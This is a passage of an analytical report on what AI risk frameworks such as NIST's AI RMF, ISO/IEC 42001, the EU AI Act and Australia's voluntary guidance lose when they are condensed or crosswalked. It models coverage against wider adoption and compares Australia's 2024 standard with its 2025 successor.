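# What AI risk frameworks lose when they are shortened, and whether wider use makes up for it

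## AI risk frameworks and the ways they are shortened

An AI risk framework is a document that sets out how organisations should find, measure and reduce the risks of artificial intelligence. Some frameworks are voluntary, some lead to a certificate, and some are law. Most are long, and a company that works in several countries may face three or four at once. Dhiman (2026) writes in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* that security staff, risk staff and lawyers usually each work from a different text and keep separate inventories, risk registers and monitoring reports for the same AI systems. This creates demand for something shorter. Governments trim their own texts, standards bodies and consultants publish crosswalks (tables that match the requirements of one framework to those of another), and some authors merge several frameworks into one short list, called a unified control set.

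More organisations may adopt a short framework, and more of them may finish it, but they lose whatever the shortening removed. Whether wider use makes up for that loss depends on what was removed and whose duty it was, and judging either requires some familiarity with the texts. Here, a requirement means one separately checkable thing that a framework calls for, whether it is labelled a control, a measure, a practice or a subcategory.

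### Three instruments

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, published its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in January 2023 under a mandate from Congress. The framework is voluntary and is meant for organisations of any size and sector that design, develop, deploy or use AI. Its Core, which sets out what organisations should do, has four functions. Govern covers policies, roles and culture. Map covers the setting in which a system will operate and the harm it could do there. Measure covers testing and monitoring, and Manage covers how the organisation responds to the risks it finds. NIST divides the functions into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, most of them a single sentence describing an outcome. For instance, the outcome in Govern 1.6 is that the organisation has a way to keep an inventory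 of its AI systems.

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) warns that its actions "do not constitute a checklist" and lets users select among its categories and subcategories. NIST also leaves each organisation to decide how much risk is acceptable. Two companies can therefore both truthfully say they use the framework even if they have carried out different parts of it.

NIST adds detail through profiles, which adapt the general framework to one technology or sector. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* page lists a generative AI profile from July 2024 and an April 2026 concept note for a critical infrastructure profile. The generative AI profile is much longer than the Core, with twelve risk areas and more than two hundred suggested actions by Dhiman's count. NIST is now revising the general framework.

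The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It is a standard for a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures that an organisation runs and keeps improving. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) is an identical national edition. The standard covers any organisation that provides or uses products or services involving AI. To conform, an organisation must meet the main clauses. Annex A lists 38 controls, on matters such as data quality, impact assessment and suppliers, but an organisation need not use all of them and may design its own.

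An accredited body can audit the organisation and issue a certificate, which Dhiman says typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year. The certificate is evidence that the organisation runs its procedures, not a finding about the safety of any particular model.

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, in force since August 2024. It mostly sorts AI systems by their intended use. It bans a few uses, places heavy requirements on those it classes as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and leaves most others largely alone. General-purpose AI models can do many different tasks, and companies build them into many products. They fit badly into this scheme, and the Act has a separate chapter for them. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that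 build on the model about its capabilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties under Article 55. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists four: evaluating the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave); assessing and mitigating systemic risks; monitoring and reporting serious incidents; and ensuring adequate cybersecurity. Whether a model falls into this category depends mainly on the computing power used to train it. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* gives a threshold of 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) for general-purpose models. The threshold for systemic risk is a hundred times higher, at 10²⁵, and the Commission is reviewing it.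 Providers can use a separate Code of Practice to show that they comply. The AI Act is the only one of the three instruments with a tier of duties meant for something like frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time.

### Why a frontier developer needs different requirements

A developer trains a model, and a deployer uses one in a product or in its own operations. Suppose an insurer runs a chatbot on its website, using a model that it rents from a frontier developer. The insurer's risks come from how it uses the model. The chatbot might give wrong answers about a policy, leak personal data, or keep customers from reaching a human. The insurer is well placed to test for these problems, but the developer is not because, as NIST points out, organisations that develop AI systems often do not know how others may use them.

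For other risks the positions are reversed. The insurer cannot find out before release whether the model would help someone make a biological weapon, because it has no access to the model and probably no biologists. If it declined to buy the model, the other customers would still have it. The insurer also cannot guard the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model, because they are stored on the developer's machines. It may not know that the developer's staff are already working with a stronger model.

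A flaw in the underlying model also affects more people than a badly configured chatbot, because it goes into every product built on the model, while the insurer's mistake harms its own customers. This capacity to spread is part of the legal definition of systemic risk, which the *Article 55* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives as a risk that is specific to high-impact capabilities and can spread "at scale across the value chain".

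The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, offers a sensible rule for dividing the work. In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) advise an organisation to take on the tasks for which it has substantially more information, capability or opportunity than others in the chain. European law makes a similar split. The company that built the model keeps the duties attached to the model, while the company that integrates it into a system takes on the duties attached to the system (PPC Land, *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*).

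NIST's Core and ISO/IEC 42001 address developers and deployers in the same sentences. A sentence that has to apply to both an insurer and a frontier laboratory will seldom mention model weights or weapons.

### Eight test items

This report uses the eight items below to check what happens to frontier-model requirements when someone shortens a text. We compiled the list ourselves, and no regulator has endorsed it as a set. The items come from the fuller texts, mainly the AI Act and the Berkeley profile, in which Barrett and colleagues go through NIST's subcategories and add guidance for developers of large, state-of-the-art models.

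| Test item | What the developer does | Where a fuller text has it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Dangerous-capability tests before release | Tests whether the model could give serious help with, say, cyberattacks or biological weapons | Barrett and colleagues, Measure 1.1; AI Act, Article 55 |
| 2. Thresholds that trigger action | Fixes in advance the level of risk or capability at which set measures begin | Barrett and colleagues, Map 1.5 |
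| 3. Safeguards against loss of control | Looks for, and guards against, a model that people can no longer direct or switch off | Barrett and colleagues, Map 5.1 and Manage 2.4 |
| 4. Protection of model weights | Keeps outsiders and unauthorised staff from copying the model | Barrett and colleagues, Measure 2.7; AI Act, Article 55 |
| 5. Rules for models used inside the developer | Applies risk controls to models that only its own staff use | AI Act, recital 97, in part |
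| 6. Evaluation by outsiders | Lets independent experts examine the model or the developer's safety work | Barrett and colleagues, Manage 1.3 |
| 7. Reporting of serious incidents | Tells the authorities when something has gone badly wrong | AI Act, Article 55 |
| 8. A duty to stop or withhold a model | Halts development or release when the risk is unacceptable | Barrett and colleagues, Manage 1.1 and Map 1.5 |

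The items depend on one another, so a shortened version that omits one can disable two or three. Without a threshold, a dangerous-capability test produces a report but doesn't lead to a decision. A threshold doesn't constrain the developer unless crossing it triggers a duty to stop. Without outside evaluation, only the developer knows whether it ran the test properly.

Item 5 has the weakest legal basis. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not cover models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), however, a model normally counts as being on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The exception for purely internal processes does not apply to models with systemic risk. The Act can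 therefore cover a frontier model used in the developer's own operations, but may not cover one still in the research stage.

Checking a text against the list takes some care, because general frameworks contain many provisions that nearly match its items. NIST's Measure 1.3 calls for assessments by internal experts who were not front-line developers "and/or independent assessors". A company can satisfy that with its own employees, so it does not meet item 6. Control A.8.4 of ISO/IEC 42001 calls for a plan for communicating incidents to users. The next control has the organisation identify its existing obligations to report to other interested parties but adds no new ones, so item 7 is missing as well.

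On item 8, NIST says that when catastrophic risks are present, "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner", but this sentence is in the introductory part of the framework, outside the 72 subcategories. The nearest subcategory, Manage 1.1, covers only determining whether development or deployment should proceed. Anyone who builds a short list from the subcategories will therefore lose the instruction to stop, even before cutting any of them. Barrett and colleagues quote the instruction in their guidance on risk tolerance, Map 1.5, where a developer working through the requirements will see it.

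The list omits bias, privacy and copyright. NIST has subcategories for bias and privacy, the AI Act has duties on copyright, and all three matter more to the insurer than anything in the table. A framework could leave out all eight items and still serve most deployers well.

### Five ways to shorten a framework

Deleting removes a requirement or a subject entirely. According to NIST's page for *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to revise the framework to eliminate references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The whole category Govern 3 is about workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, so the revision affects requirements as well as the surrounding prose.

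Merging replaces several requirements with one. Dhiman describes UGAF-ITS, a scheme for intelligent transport systems that consolidates all three instruments into twelve controls.

Generalising keeps a requirement but words it so broadly that its specific demand is lost. Barrett and colleagues ask developers to use red teams (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) to identify dangerous capabilities. If an editor replaced this with NIST's Measure 2.6, which calls for regular evaluation for "safety risks", a developer could comply without testing whether the model can help with weapons.

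Demoting a duty keeps its wording but weakens its force, either by making it optional or by postponing it. The European Union's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments agreed in May 2026, postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside already regulated products to August 2028. A postponed duty will still take effect if legislators keep the new date, but an optional one may never take effect anywhere.

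Changing whom a requirement addresses moves the duty from one party to another. For example, a developer's duty to test a model for dangerous capabilities could be rewritten as a duty on customers to check that their suppliers behave responsibly, which is roughly the requirement in control A.10.3 of ISO/IEC 42001. A count of topics would show no loss because the subject is still mentioned, but the only party able to run the test before release would no longer have to.

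These operations overlap. Merging a specific requirement with a vague one usually means generalising, since the new sentence must cover both. Someone who merges a developer's duty with a deployer's will often write "the organisation", which leaves unclear whose duty it is. Deletion is the easiest of the five to detect, because readers can find it by comparing the old text with the new. They can miss the other four unless they ask what a company could now do without breaching the framework.

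### Lost content and removed repetition

That question also separates harmful cuts from harmless ones. The shortening has lost content if some conduct would breach the long text but satisfy the short one. Otherwise, the editor has only removed repetition.

Annex B of ISO/IEC 42001 repeats the controls of Annex A almost word for word, with "should" in place of "shall", and adds guidance under each. Cutting the repeated sentences would change nobody's obligations, but cutting the guidance would remove detail that the controls lack. Control A.3.3, a single sentence, requires the organisation to have a process for reporting concerns about its role with respect to an AI system. The guidance adds options for anonymity, qualified staff, powers to investigate and protection from reprisals. A company that ran a complaints inbox and then punished the people who wrote to it would satisfy the control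 but go against the guidance. The loss from cutting the guidance is still smaller than this example suggests, because Annex B is advice, and an organisation does not have to justify leaving any of it out.

Much of the duplication that leads companies to adopt unified control sets is repetition in this sense. A company can use one good inventory of AI systems for a certificate, an internal risk programme and a legal file, and it gains nothing by keeping three.

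Risk assessment is harder to merge. All three instruments call for it in some form, but as Dhiman argues, they differ in what counts as risk. Under the AI Act, a system's tier depends largely on whether its intended purpose is on a list legislators drew up in advance. Under NIST's framework, the organisation measures risk in context and keeps measuring it, while ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the definition of high risk to context, contract or law. An employer could judge its recruitment software low-risk by its own measurements and still have a high-risk system under the Act. A merged control that read "assess the risks of each AI system" would let that employer rely on its own assessment alone.

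## Formal analysis: what a mapping preserves, and how much adoption must rise to compensate

A merged control usually begins as a row in a crosswalk. Before merging two requirements, someone has to decide that they match, and "match" can mean several things.

### Five relations between requirements

NIST has a vocabulary for these meanings. In *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) set out the method experts must follow when submitting a mapping to NIST's online catalogue. They wrote it for cybersecurity and privacy documents but expect it to work for other material. One version of the method borrows from set theory, treating each requirement as a set of contents and allowing five relations between requirements A and B.

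| Relation of A to B | Meaning | AI example | Does a company that meets A also meet B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Same content, though perhaps in other words | A: a control in ISO/IEC 42001. B: the same control in the Indian national edition | Yes |
| Subset | B has everything in A and more | A: attack the model to find its weaknesses. B: evaluate the model, including by such attacks (AI Act, Article 55) | Only in part |
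| Superset | A has everything in B and more | A: have outside experts assess the system. B: have it assessed by outsiders or by staff who did not build it (NIST, Measure 1.3) | Yes |
| Intersects | Some overlap, but each has content that the other lacks | A: plan how to tell users about incidents (ISO/IEC 42001, A.8.4). B: report serious incidents to the authorities (AI Act, Article 55) | Only in part |
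| Not related | No overlap | A: build a diverse workforce (NIST, Govern 3). B: protect the model's weights | No |

A is stricter than Measure 1.3, because a company that brings in outside assessors satisfies both, while one that uses its own staff satisfies only Measure 1.3. The superset row may still look reversed, because Measure 1.3 covers more kinds of assessor and someone comparing subjects would call it broader. The NIST definitions allow "content" to mean either the subjects a requirement covers or what a company must do. For vague requirements, these two readings can give opposite answers.

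For dangerous-capability tests, it matters whether a mapping compares subjects or requirements. A test of whether a model can help with weapons is, by subject, a subset of NIST's Measure 2.6 on safety risks. Scarfone and colleagues' table for converting set relations into statements about support changes "subset of" to "integral to", meaning that nobody can achieve the broader requirement without the narrower one. That is false here, because a developer can satisfy Measure 2.6 without such a test. Anyone who wants to know what a shorter text has lost should therefore compare what each version requires companies to do.

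The mapper also gives a rationale for the relation, which can be syntactic (based on the wording), semantic (based on the meaning) or functional (based on the result of carrying the requirement out). The same pair of requirements can have different relations under different rationales. Scarfone and colleagues compare two sentences about managing credentials that are identical except for a slight difference in word order and the use of "users" in one and "individuals" in the other. The sentences intersect under the syntactic rationale but are equal under the semantic one, provided that both documents use the two words for the same people.

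A functional comparison can also miss a demotion from "shall" to "should". A company carrying out a control in ISO/IEC 42001 would do the same thing under either wording, so the functional relation is "equal" even though the two versions differ in force.

### What "maps to" leaves out

Many published tables record only that two requirements are related, not how. Scarfone and colleagues call such a table a concept crosswalk. It rules out only the last of the five relations, and a reader cannot tell which of the other four applies. If the true relation is "equal" or "superset", a company that meets A has met B. If it is "subset" or "intersects", part of B is still undone.

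Tables also often omit the size of the overlap, even when they name a relation. *National Online Informative References (OLIR) Program* (Keller, Quinn and colleagues, 2024) describes NIST's catalogue of mappings, where contributors can choose to score the strength of a relationship. The score is subjective, and NIST prescribes no method for assigning it. "Intersects" can therefore describe two requirements that are nearly the same or two that share one minor step.

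Anyone can turn a detailed mapping into a crosswalk by removing a column, but restoring that column requires an expert to reread both documents. Scarfone and colleagues recommend set relations mainly for texts in which few pairs merely intersect, such as two versions of one standard. The main AI instruments are less alike. Dhiman describes the mapping between them as many-to-many, and notes that an organisation-wide control under ISO/IEC 42001 does not automatically fulfil the AI Act's data duties for a particular high-risk system. I expect "intersects" would be the most common label in an accurate mapping between AI instruments.

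A plain crosswalk is still useful. It takes little effort to produce, and it works well for pointing readers to more information on a topic, the first use that Scarfone and colleagues list. They add that users still have to read both documents to understand how the requirements relate. Problems arise when someone skips that reading and uses the table to decide what to cut, or to claim that complying with one framework amounts to complying with another.

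How an editor can merge two requirements depends on the relation between them. If they are equal, merging loses nothing. If one contains the other, the editor can keep the larger. If they intersect, the editor must either write a sentence long enough to cover both or keep the common part and lose the rest of each.

In the last case, keeping the stricter requirement is not always possible, because sometimes neither is stricter. Suppose one framework requires a report to the regulator within two days, and another requires a report to the regulator and affected users within fifteen. The first has the stricter deadline, but the second requires notifying more people. *UGAF-ITS* (2026), the paper behind the transport scheme with twelve controls, therefore treats strictness as a partial order, which means that some pairs of requirements cannot be ranked.

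### Mapping through a third text

When no table links two documents directly, people often link them through a third. NIST's catalogue has a tool for this. In an example from Keller and colleagues, a user wants to compare a requirement in one NIST security publication with the NIST Cybersecurity Framework. The requirement and four of the Framework's subcategories map to the same control on system inventories in a third publication, so the tool offers those four subcategories as candidates.

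Keller and colleagues warn that a company that meets one of two mapped requirements has not necessarily met the other, even where the table lists them as "equal". NIST calls relationships inferred in this way non-authoritative and a starting point for comparison.

The reason for the warning is that overlap does not carry over. Take three requirements for a frontier developer:

- A: test whether the model helps with biological weapons, and whether it helps with cyberattacks.
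- B: test whether the model helps with cyberattacks, and protect its weights from theft.
- C: protect the weights from theft, and check the backgrounds of staff who can reach them.

A and B share the cyberattack test, and B and C share the protection of weights, but A and C share nothing. A crosswalk still maps A to B and B to C, so an editor who relied on that chain could keep only C to represent all three and lose both dangerous-capability tests.

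*On Redundant Topological Constraints* (Li, Long and colleagues, 2014) studies regions on a map, which can stand in the same five relations, and gives the full table of what follows from each pair of relations. If A overlaps B and B overlaps C, all five relations between A and C remain possible. If A lies inside B and B lies inside C, then A lies inside C. In general, when A and C each share something with B, they are certain to share something with each other only if B lies inside or equals one of them.

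Linking two requirements through a broader one therefore reveals little about how they relate. If A and C are both subsets of B, all five relations between A and C again remain possible. A rule on staff training and a rule on guarding model weights both fit in subject under a control such as "manage AI risks", but they have nothing else in common. Unified control sets rely on such broad controls to connect their sources.

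If requirement A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C. In practice, though, "equal" often means that someone judged two requirements close enough, and small differences add up along a chain. The World Wide Web Consortium's *SKOS Reference*, a standard for linking vocabularies such as library subject headings, therefore labels exact and close matches separately. Only exact matches carry through a chain, which avoids "compound errors" when people combine mappings across more than two vocabularies. The standard is meant largely for information retrieval, where a bad link may bring up an irrelevant document. A bad link between AI frameworks could remove a safety test, so mapping them calls for more caution.

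### How much a chain guarantees

If the overlaps are known as percentages, the worst case is easy to calculate. Suppose that three texts each have the same number of requirements, and that B shares a proportion p of its requirements with A and a proportion q with C. Then a proportion 1 − p of B is missing from A, and a proportion 1 − q is missing from C. At worst these are different requirements, and the part of B found in both A and C is 1 − (1 − p) − (1 − q). A and C are therefore certain to share at least

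max(0, p + q − 1).

If each step has an overlap of 80%, the guaranteed minimum overlap after two steps is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1, or 60%. Applying the formula again gives 0.6 + 0.8 − 1, or 40%, after three steps. The minimum falls to 20% after four steps and to zero after five.

The worst case can occur. Suppose a text of 100 requirements has a series of successors, each of which replaces 20 more of the original requirements with new ones. Every text shares 80 requirements with the one before it, so each crosswalk looks good on its own. But counting the original as the first text, the third shares only 60 requirements with it, and the sixth shares none.

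This is a lower bound. The true overlap may be much higher, because the third text could restore everything the second left out. If editors only delete, the overlap can be calculated exactly. Keeping 80% of a text that kept 80% of the original leaves 64% of the original. This calculation doesn't work for crosswalks between separately written frameworks, because the middle framework has material of its own, and the third may match that material rather than what the middle one shares with the first.

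A long middle text weakens the guarantee further. Suppose A has 50 requirements, B has 250, and 40 of A's requirements (80%) appear in B. If C contains 80% of B's requirements, it omits 50, and those 50 could include all 40 that came from A.

A version of the bound holds for texts of any length. It measures overlap by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of shared requirements divided by the number of distinct requirements in the two texts together. The matching distance is one minus this similarity, and *On the Triangle Inequality for the Jaccard Distance in Arbitrary Lattices* (2026) notes that it obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from A to C is at most the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Rearranging gives the same formula with similarities in place of p and q, but the numbers are lower. Two texts of 100 requirements that share 80 have 120 distinct requirements,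 so their similarity is 67%, and two such steps guarantee a similarity of only 33%. The paper also cites a more general result by Kosub, which implies that the bound still holds if some requirements count for more than others.

### Why an average can hide the loss

Even without a chain, a shorter version of a framework can have high overall coverage and still omit a whole group of requirements. Suppose that 10 of a framework's 100 requirements concern frontier models. A shorter version with 90% coverage contains 90 of the 100, and the 10 it omits could be the 10 on frontier models.

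More generally, if a group makes up a proportion g of the requirements and overall coverage is c, the share of the group that is certain to survive is max(0, 1 − (1 − c)/g). For a group of ten in a hundred, 95% coverage guarantees that five survive, and it takes 99% to guarantee nine. Chaining two mappings with 95% coverage between texts of equal length guarantees only 90% overall, which is too low to guarantee that any of the ten survive.

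Someone who merges several frameworks tends to keep what they have in common, and of the three main instruments only the AI Act has a separate tier of duties for the most capable models. Ordinary editing could therefore plausibly remove all ten requirements for frontier models, whereas deleting ten requirements at random would remove only one of them on average. Publishing coverage separately for each group of requirements would show this loss.

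### The break-even

Set against these losses is the hope that more organisations will use the shorter text. A simple model makes the trade explicit:

benefit = adoption × completion × risk-weighted coverage.

Adoption is the share of intended organisations that take up the framework. Completion is the share of its requirements that an adopter carries out. Each requirement in the full text has a weight for the harm it would prevent. Risk-weighted coverage is the total weight of the requirements that remain divided by the total weight of them all, so the full text has a coverage of 1.

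If the shorter text has coverage c, it does more good than the full text when

(adoption × completion of the short text) ÷ (adoption × completion of the full text) > 1/c.

Adoption times completion has to rise 1.11-fold at 90% coverage, 1.67-fold at 60%, and 2.5-fold at 40%. The increase can come from either or both, so a text that attracts no new users can still make up for its lost coverage if its existing users finish a large enough share of it.

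Two illustrative cases, both with coverage falling to 60%, show how much depends on the starting point. In the first, 20% of small deployers, such as local insurers and clinics, use the full framework, and a short version would raise this to 40% without changing completion. Adoption doubles, which is more than the required 1.67-fold increase. If the benefit of every deployer using the full text is 1, the benefit rises from 0.20 to 0.40 × 0.6 = 0.24, an improvement of a fifth. The break-even point is 33% adoption.

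Now suppose that 70% of frontier developers already use the full framework. Adoption can then rise at most 1.43-fold, to 100%. Even if every developer adopted the shortened version, the benefit would fall from 0.70 to 0.60. Breaking even would also require completion to rise by about a sixth, for instance from 60% to 70%.

Higher completion cannot always make up for the short text's lower coverage either. Neither adoption nor completion can exceed 100%, so the short text's benefit cannot exceed its coverage. If the developers who use the full framework carry out 90% of it, the current benefit is 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63. A text with 60% coverage would then provide less benefit than the full framework, even if every developer adopted and fully completed it.

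The two cases use the same coverage to keep the arithmetic simple, but one short text can have very different coverage for different readers. An example is the version that dropped all ten frontier requirements out of a hundred. For an insurer, those ten prevented almost nothing, so the text's risk-weighted coverage may be close to 100%, and almost any new user is a gain. For a frontier developer, the ten might carry 60% of the weight. Coverage would then be 40%, and adoption would have to rise 2.5-fold to compensate, which is impossible for any group whose adoption starts above 40%.

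### Where the model is weak

The formula adds up requirements as though each worked alone, but a dangerous-capability test, a threshold, an outside check and a duty to stop depend on one another. If a short text keeps the first three and drops the duty to stop, it still scores three quarters of the value of all four, although the developer could release a model that crosses the threshold.

Dependence can also favour the short text. Suppose users of a long framework have a 60% chance of carrying out any given requirement, independently of the others. Only 13% of them will have all four links in place. If a short text kept all four and its users had a 95% chance of carrying out each one, the share with the whole chain would be 81%. This result depends on whether the editor understood which requirements belong together.

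Multiplying completion by coverage also assumes that adopters skip important and unimportant requirements at the same rate. If users of the long text already ignore everything the editor plans to cut, cutting it loses nothing. But the loss is larger than the formula implies if users concentrate on the most important requirements and the editor cuts those.

Adopters also differ in how much harm they could do. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 deployers have one unit of potential harm each and ten frontier developers have 100 units each, so each group totals 1,000 units. The example uses the adoption figures from the two cases and assumes that every developer adopts the short text and that completion is 100% throughout.

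| | Organisations using it | Benefit from deployers | Benefit from developers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text for everyone | 207 | 200 | 700 | 900 |
| Short text for everyone | 410 | 240 | 600 | 840 |
| Short text for deployers, full text for developers | 407 | 240 | 700 | 940 |

Nearly twice as many organisations adopt the short text, and applying the formula to the whole population would give a gain of 19%. The actual result is a loss of 7%, because the gain among a thousand small users is smaller than the loss among ten large ones. At these adoption rates, the short text does worse than the full text whenever the developers account for more than about 29% of the total potential harm. Giving each group its own text works better than using either text for both.

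The formula's last weakness is that it assumes the short text replaces the long one entirely. If both remain available, the outcome depends on how many of the long text's users switch. Suppose again that 70% of frontier developers use the full text, and that all the others take up a short one with 60% coverage. The benefit rises from 0.70 to 0.88 if no existing users switch, but falls to 0.60 if they all do. It breaks even when about 64% of them switch, or about 32% if only half of the other developers take up the short text.

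The case for the short text would be stronger if deployers also moved in the other direction, from the short text to the full framework. The formula doesn't include this effect. A small deployer that starts with ten requirements may find them manageable and go on to the full framework, or it may equally decide that ten are enough. Which is more common can't be calculated from the formula.

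## Comparing texts: successive versions of voluntary guidance

Getting a coverage figure for the break-even formula requires reading two versions side by side. Australia is a good case because, in little more than a year, its government published a long voluntary framework, a condensed successor, a much shorter version for beginners, and an official crosswalk from the first text to the second.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* in September 2024. It has ten "guardrails" on matters such as accountability, testing, human oversight and record-keeping, which by our count contain 116 numbered requirements. The Department wrote it mainly for deployers because, as the *Introduction to the standard* explains, most Australian businesses using AI are deployers and they had the greatest need for guidance. The Department promised more complex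 guidance for developers in the next version. Until then, the standard would reach developers through their customers, because nine of the ten guardrails came with advice on what to agree with suppliers, often in a contract.

The standard's first nine guardrails closely followed mandatory ones that the government was then proposing for high-risk settings, and the Department told companies that the standard showed what future law might look like.

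### From ten guardrails to six practices

In October 2025 the National AI Centre, which is part of the Department, published the successor, *Guidance for AI Adoption*. It has six practices and comes in two versions. *Implementation practices* is for governance professionals and technical experts, and *Foundations* is for organisations new to AI.

The Centre had earlier planned a second version of the standard that would refine the ten guardrails and add guidance on labelling AI-generated content, as the auditing firm BABL AI reported in *Australia to Expand Voluntary AI Safety Standards*. In consultations in 2024 and 2025, technical experts and people with advanced AI programmes said they valued the standard as a benchmark for their own procedures, while most of industry, especially small and medium-sized firms, wanted more accessible and streamlined guidance. Some also asked for more help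 with buying AI systems. The Centre also cites a survey, the Responsible AI Index, in which far more organisations endorsed ethical AI than practised it.

Lee Hickin, who heads the Centre, said at the launch of the *Guidance for AI Adoption* that it had "streamlined" the ten guardrails. *Implementation practices* has 74 numbered practices, 36% fewer than the 116 requirements of 2024. That overstates the cut, because many of the new practices have several lettered parts. (Both texts use the same style of numbering. Below, a numbered "requirement" is from 2024 and a numbered "practice" is from 2025.)

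Organisations also commit to less under the new text. In *The 10 guardrails*, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources told them that they would need to follow all ten to adopt the standard completely. In *Foundations*, the National AI Centre tells them to start where they are, because "you don't need to implement everything at once". This may well raise adoption, but it also removes the point at which anyone could say that an organisation had fully adopted the guidance.

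### What the successor added

The Centre says it condensed the guardrails, removed redundant language and widened the audience to include developers. Widening the audience made the text longer. Twelve of the 74 practices are labelled for developers, while the 2024 standard had only one requirement (8.1.1) written for companies that supply AI to others. General-purpose AI comes up in one of the standard's 116 requirements and in four of the 74 practices.

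The largest gain is in dangerous-capability tests. Requirement 4.3.1 called for adversarial testing of general-purpose systems, such as red teaming, but named no capability to test for. Under practice 5.3.1, developers of general-purpose AI should conduct safety evaluations "that scale with model capabilities". Its examples include offensive cyber capabilities and information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A developer could still do little under this wording, because it may choose among the examples and has no deadline. The practice is in a section on additional testing, separate from the one on testing before deployment, so a developer could run its evaluations after release and claim to have followed the practice.

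Incident reporting improved as well. The 2024 standard asked organisations to tell their suppliers about incidents and to meet existing reporting duties, such as those for data breaches. Practice 3.4.1 asks organisations to report serious incidents to "relevant regulators and/or the public" within a reasonable time, and calls it good practice to report near misses. The "and/or" is a weakness because a developer could comply by posting a notice on its website without contacting a regulator.

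Two additions concern control over models. Under Practice 6.1.3, developers should have ways to intervene when systemic risks or new capabilities emerge, such as pausing, capability evaluation or independent oversight. Under a new section on decommissioning, organisations should define in advance what would make them terminate a model and who would oversee the termination. The 2024 standard had no requirements for retiring a system.

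The guidance on model weights seems to be badly worded. Practice 4.3.2 lists information that developers should share with the companies that deploy their models, and the last entry is "Restricted and managed access to model weights and other associated artefacts." Read literally, this means developers should give those companies access to the weights, on restricted terms. The intended meaning is probably that developers should restrict access, or explain how they do so. Under Practice 5.4.2, developers should define processes for protecting their models against cybersecurity risks. This is closer to the test item, but it doesn't mention theft of the weights.

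These additions reverse one of the five operations described earlier, in which an editor turns a developer's duty into a customer's. Customers had been expected to settle these matters by contract, and the Australian drafters now address them to developers directly. They also dropped the nine notes on dealing with suppliers, although industry had asked for more help with procurement. Deployers are still advised to request a provider's test methods and results (practice 5.1.4) and to put the required information into contracts (practice 4.3.4). But nothing replaces the old note that suppliers must have adequate security and that the contract should reflect this. A foreign developer can ignore voluntary Australian guidance but would be bound by a contract with an Australian customer.

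### What the merging removed

Much of the condensing was harmless. The 2024 standard called for an inventory of AI systems with eleven kinds of entry (9.1.1). It also had separate requirements to document each system's goals (9.2.1) and scope (9.2.2) and to record all of this in the inventory (9.2.7). The Centre merged these four requirements into one practice on keeping a register, and a company with a good register loses nothing by the change.

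The guidance on testing lost more. Requirements 4.2.1, 4.2.2 and 4.3.1 total about 250 words, and the official crosswalk maps all three to practice 5.1.2, which has 27 words. Under that practice, organisations should define and communicate clear acceptance criteria and test methods that reflect the intended use, context and risks, and should test before deployment. Acceptance criteria are the standards a system must meet before the organisation accepts it for use.

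A company could now do several things that would have breached the 2024 text:

- It could test a model on the same data that it used for training, which makes the results look better than they are. Requirement 4.3.1 called for data that the system had not seen in training.
- It could adopt a criterion such as "the system treats customers fairly" with no measure attached. Requirement 4.2.1 called for criteria that were specific, objective and verifiable, each linked to an identified harm, with the "thresholds or conditions" under which the organisation would consider that harm controlled.
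- It could deploy a chatbot built on a general-purpose model without any adversarial testing. Red teaming is now one of the examples in practice 5.3.1, which is for developers only.

The drafters made the first two demands more general and changed the third from an instruction for anyone testing such a system to an option for its developer.

A change to the next step matters more for frontier models. Under requirement 4.3.3, an organisation had to review its test results "to ensure the system meets all acceptance criteria before you deploy it", and the person accountable for the system had to authorise deployment. Under practice 5.1.5, the accountable person gives a documented authorisation and rationale "based on test results". That person could comply by reviewing a failed test and recording why the system should be deployed anyway.

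The 2024 standard therefore had a test, a threshold and a rule against deploying a system that missed the threshold, although none of the three was specific to dangerous capabilities. The 2025 text has a better test but omits most of the threshold and the rule. Organisations still have to set their own criteria for unacceptable risk (practice 3.1.1) and compare each system with them (3.2.3), so a careful developer could rebuild all three steps. But none of the practices includes setting a threshold, and the word appears only in the glossary, which defines a risk threshold as a value that triggers a response.

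Practice 3.2.3 also shifts the guidance slightly towards deployment. It has organisations weigh each risk "as well as the consequence of not deploying the AI system". A note in the 2024 standard did roughly the opposite, warning organisations not to let the benefits of AI lead them to overlook its potential harms. Considering the consequences of not deploying is reasonable, since a hospital that rejects a useful diagnostic tool may also harm patients. But it also gives a company under commercial pressure an easy argument for release.

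The guidance on audits lost some detail. Under requirement 4.5.1, audit teams should have the necessary independence and expertise, and the system's developers should not lead the audit. Under practice 5.3.3, organisations should only decide whether a system needs regular audits and conduct them when required. Practice 5.3.2 partly fills the gap with an independent review of the testing for general-purpose AI and other higher-risk cases. The reviewers may be "internal or external", so the practice fails the test item on outside evaluation for the same reason as NIST's Measure 1.3.

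### The official crosswalk

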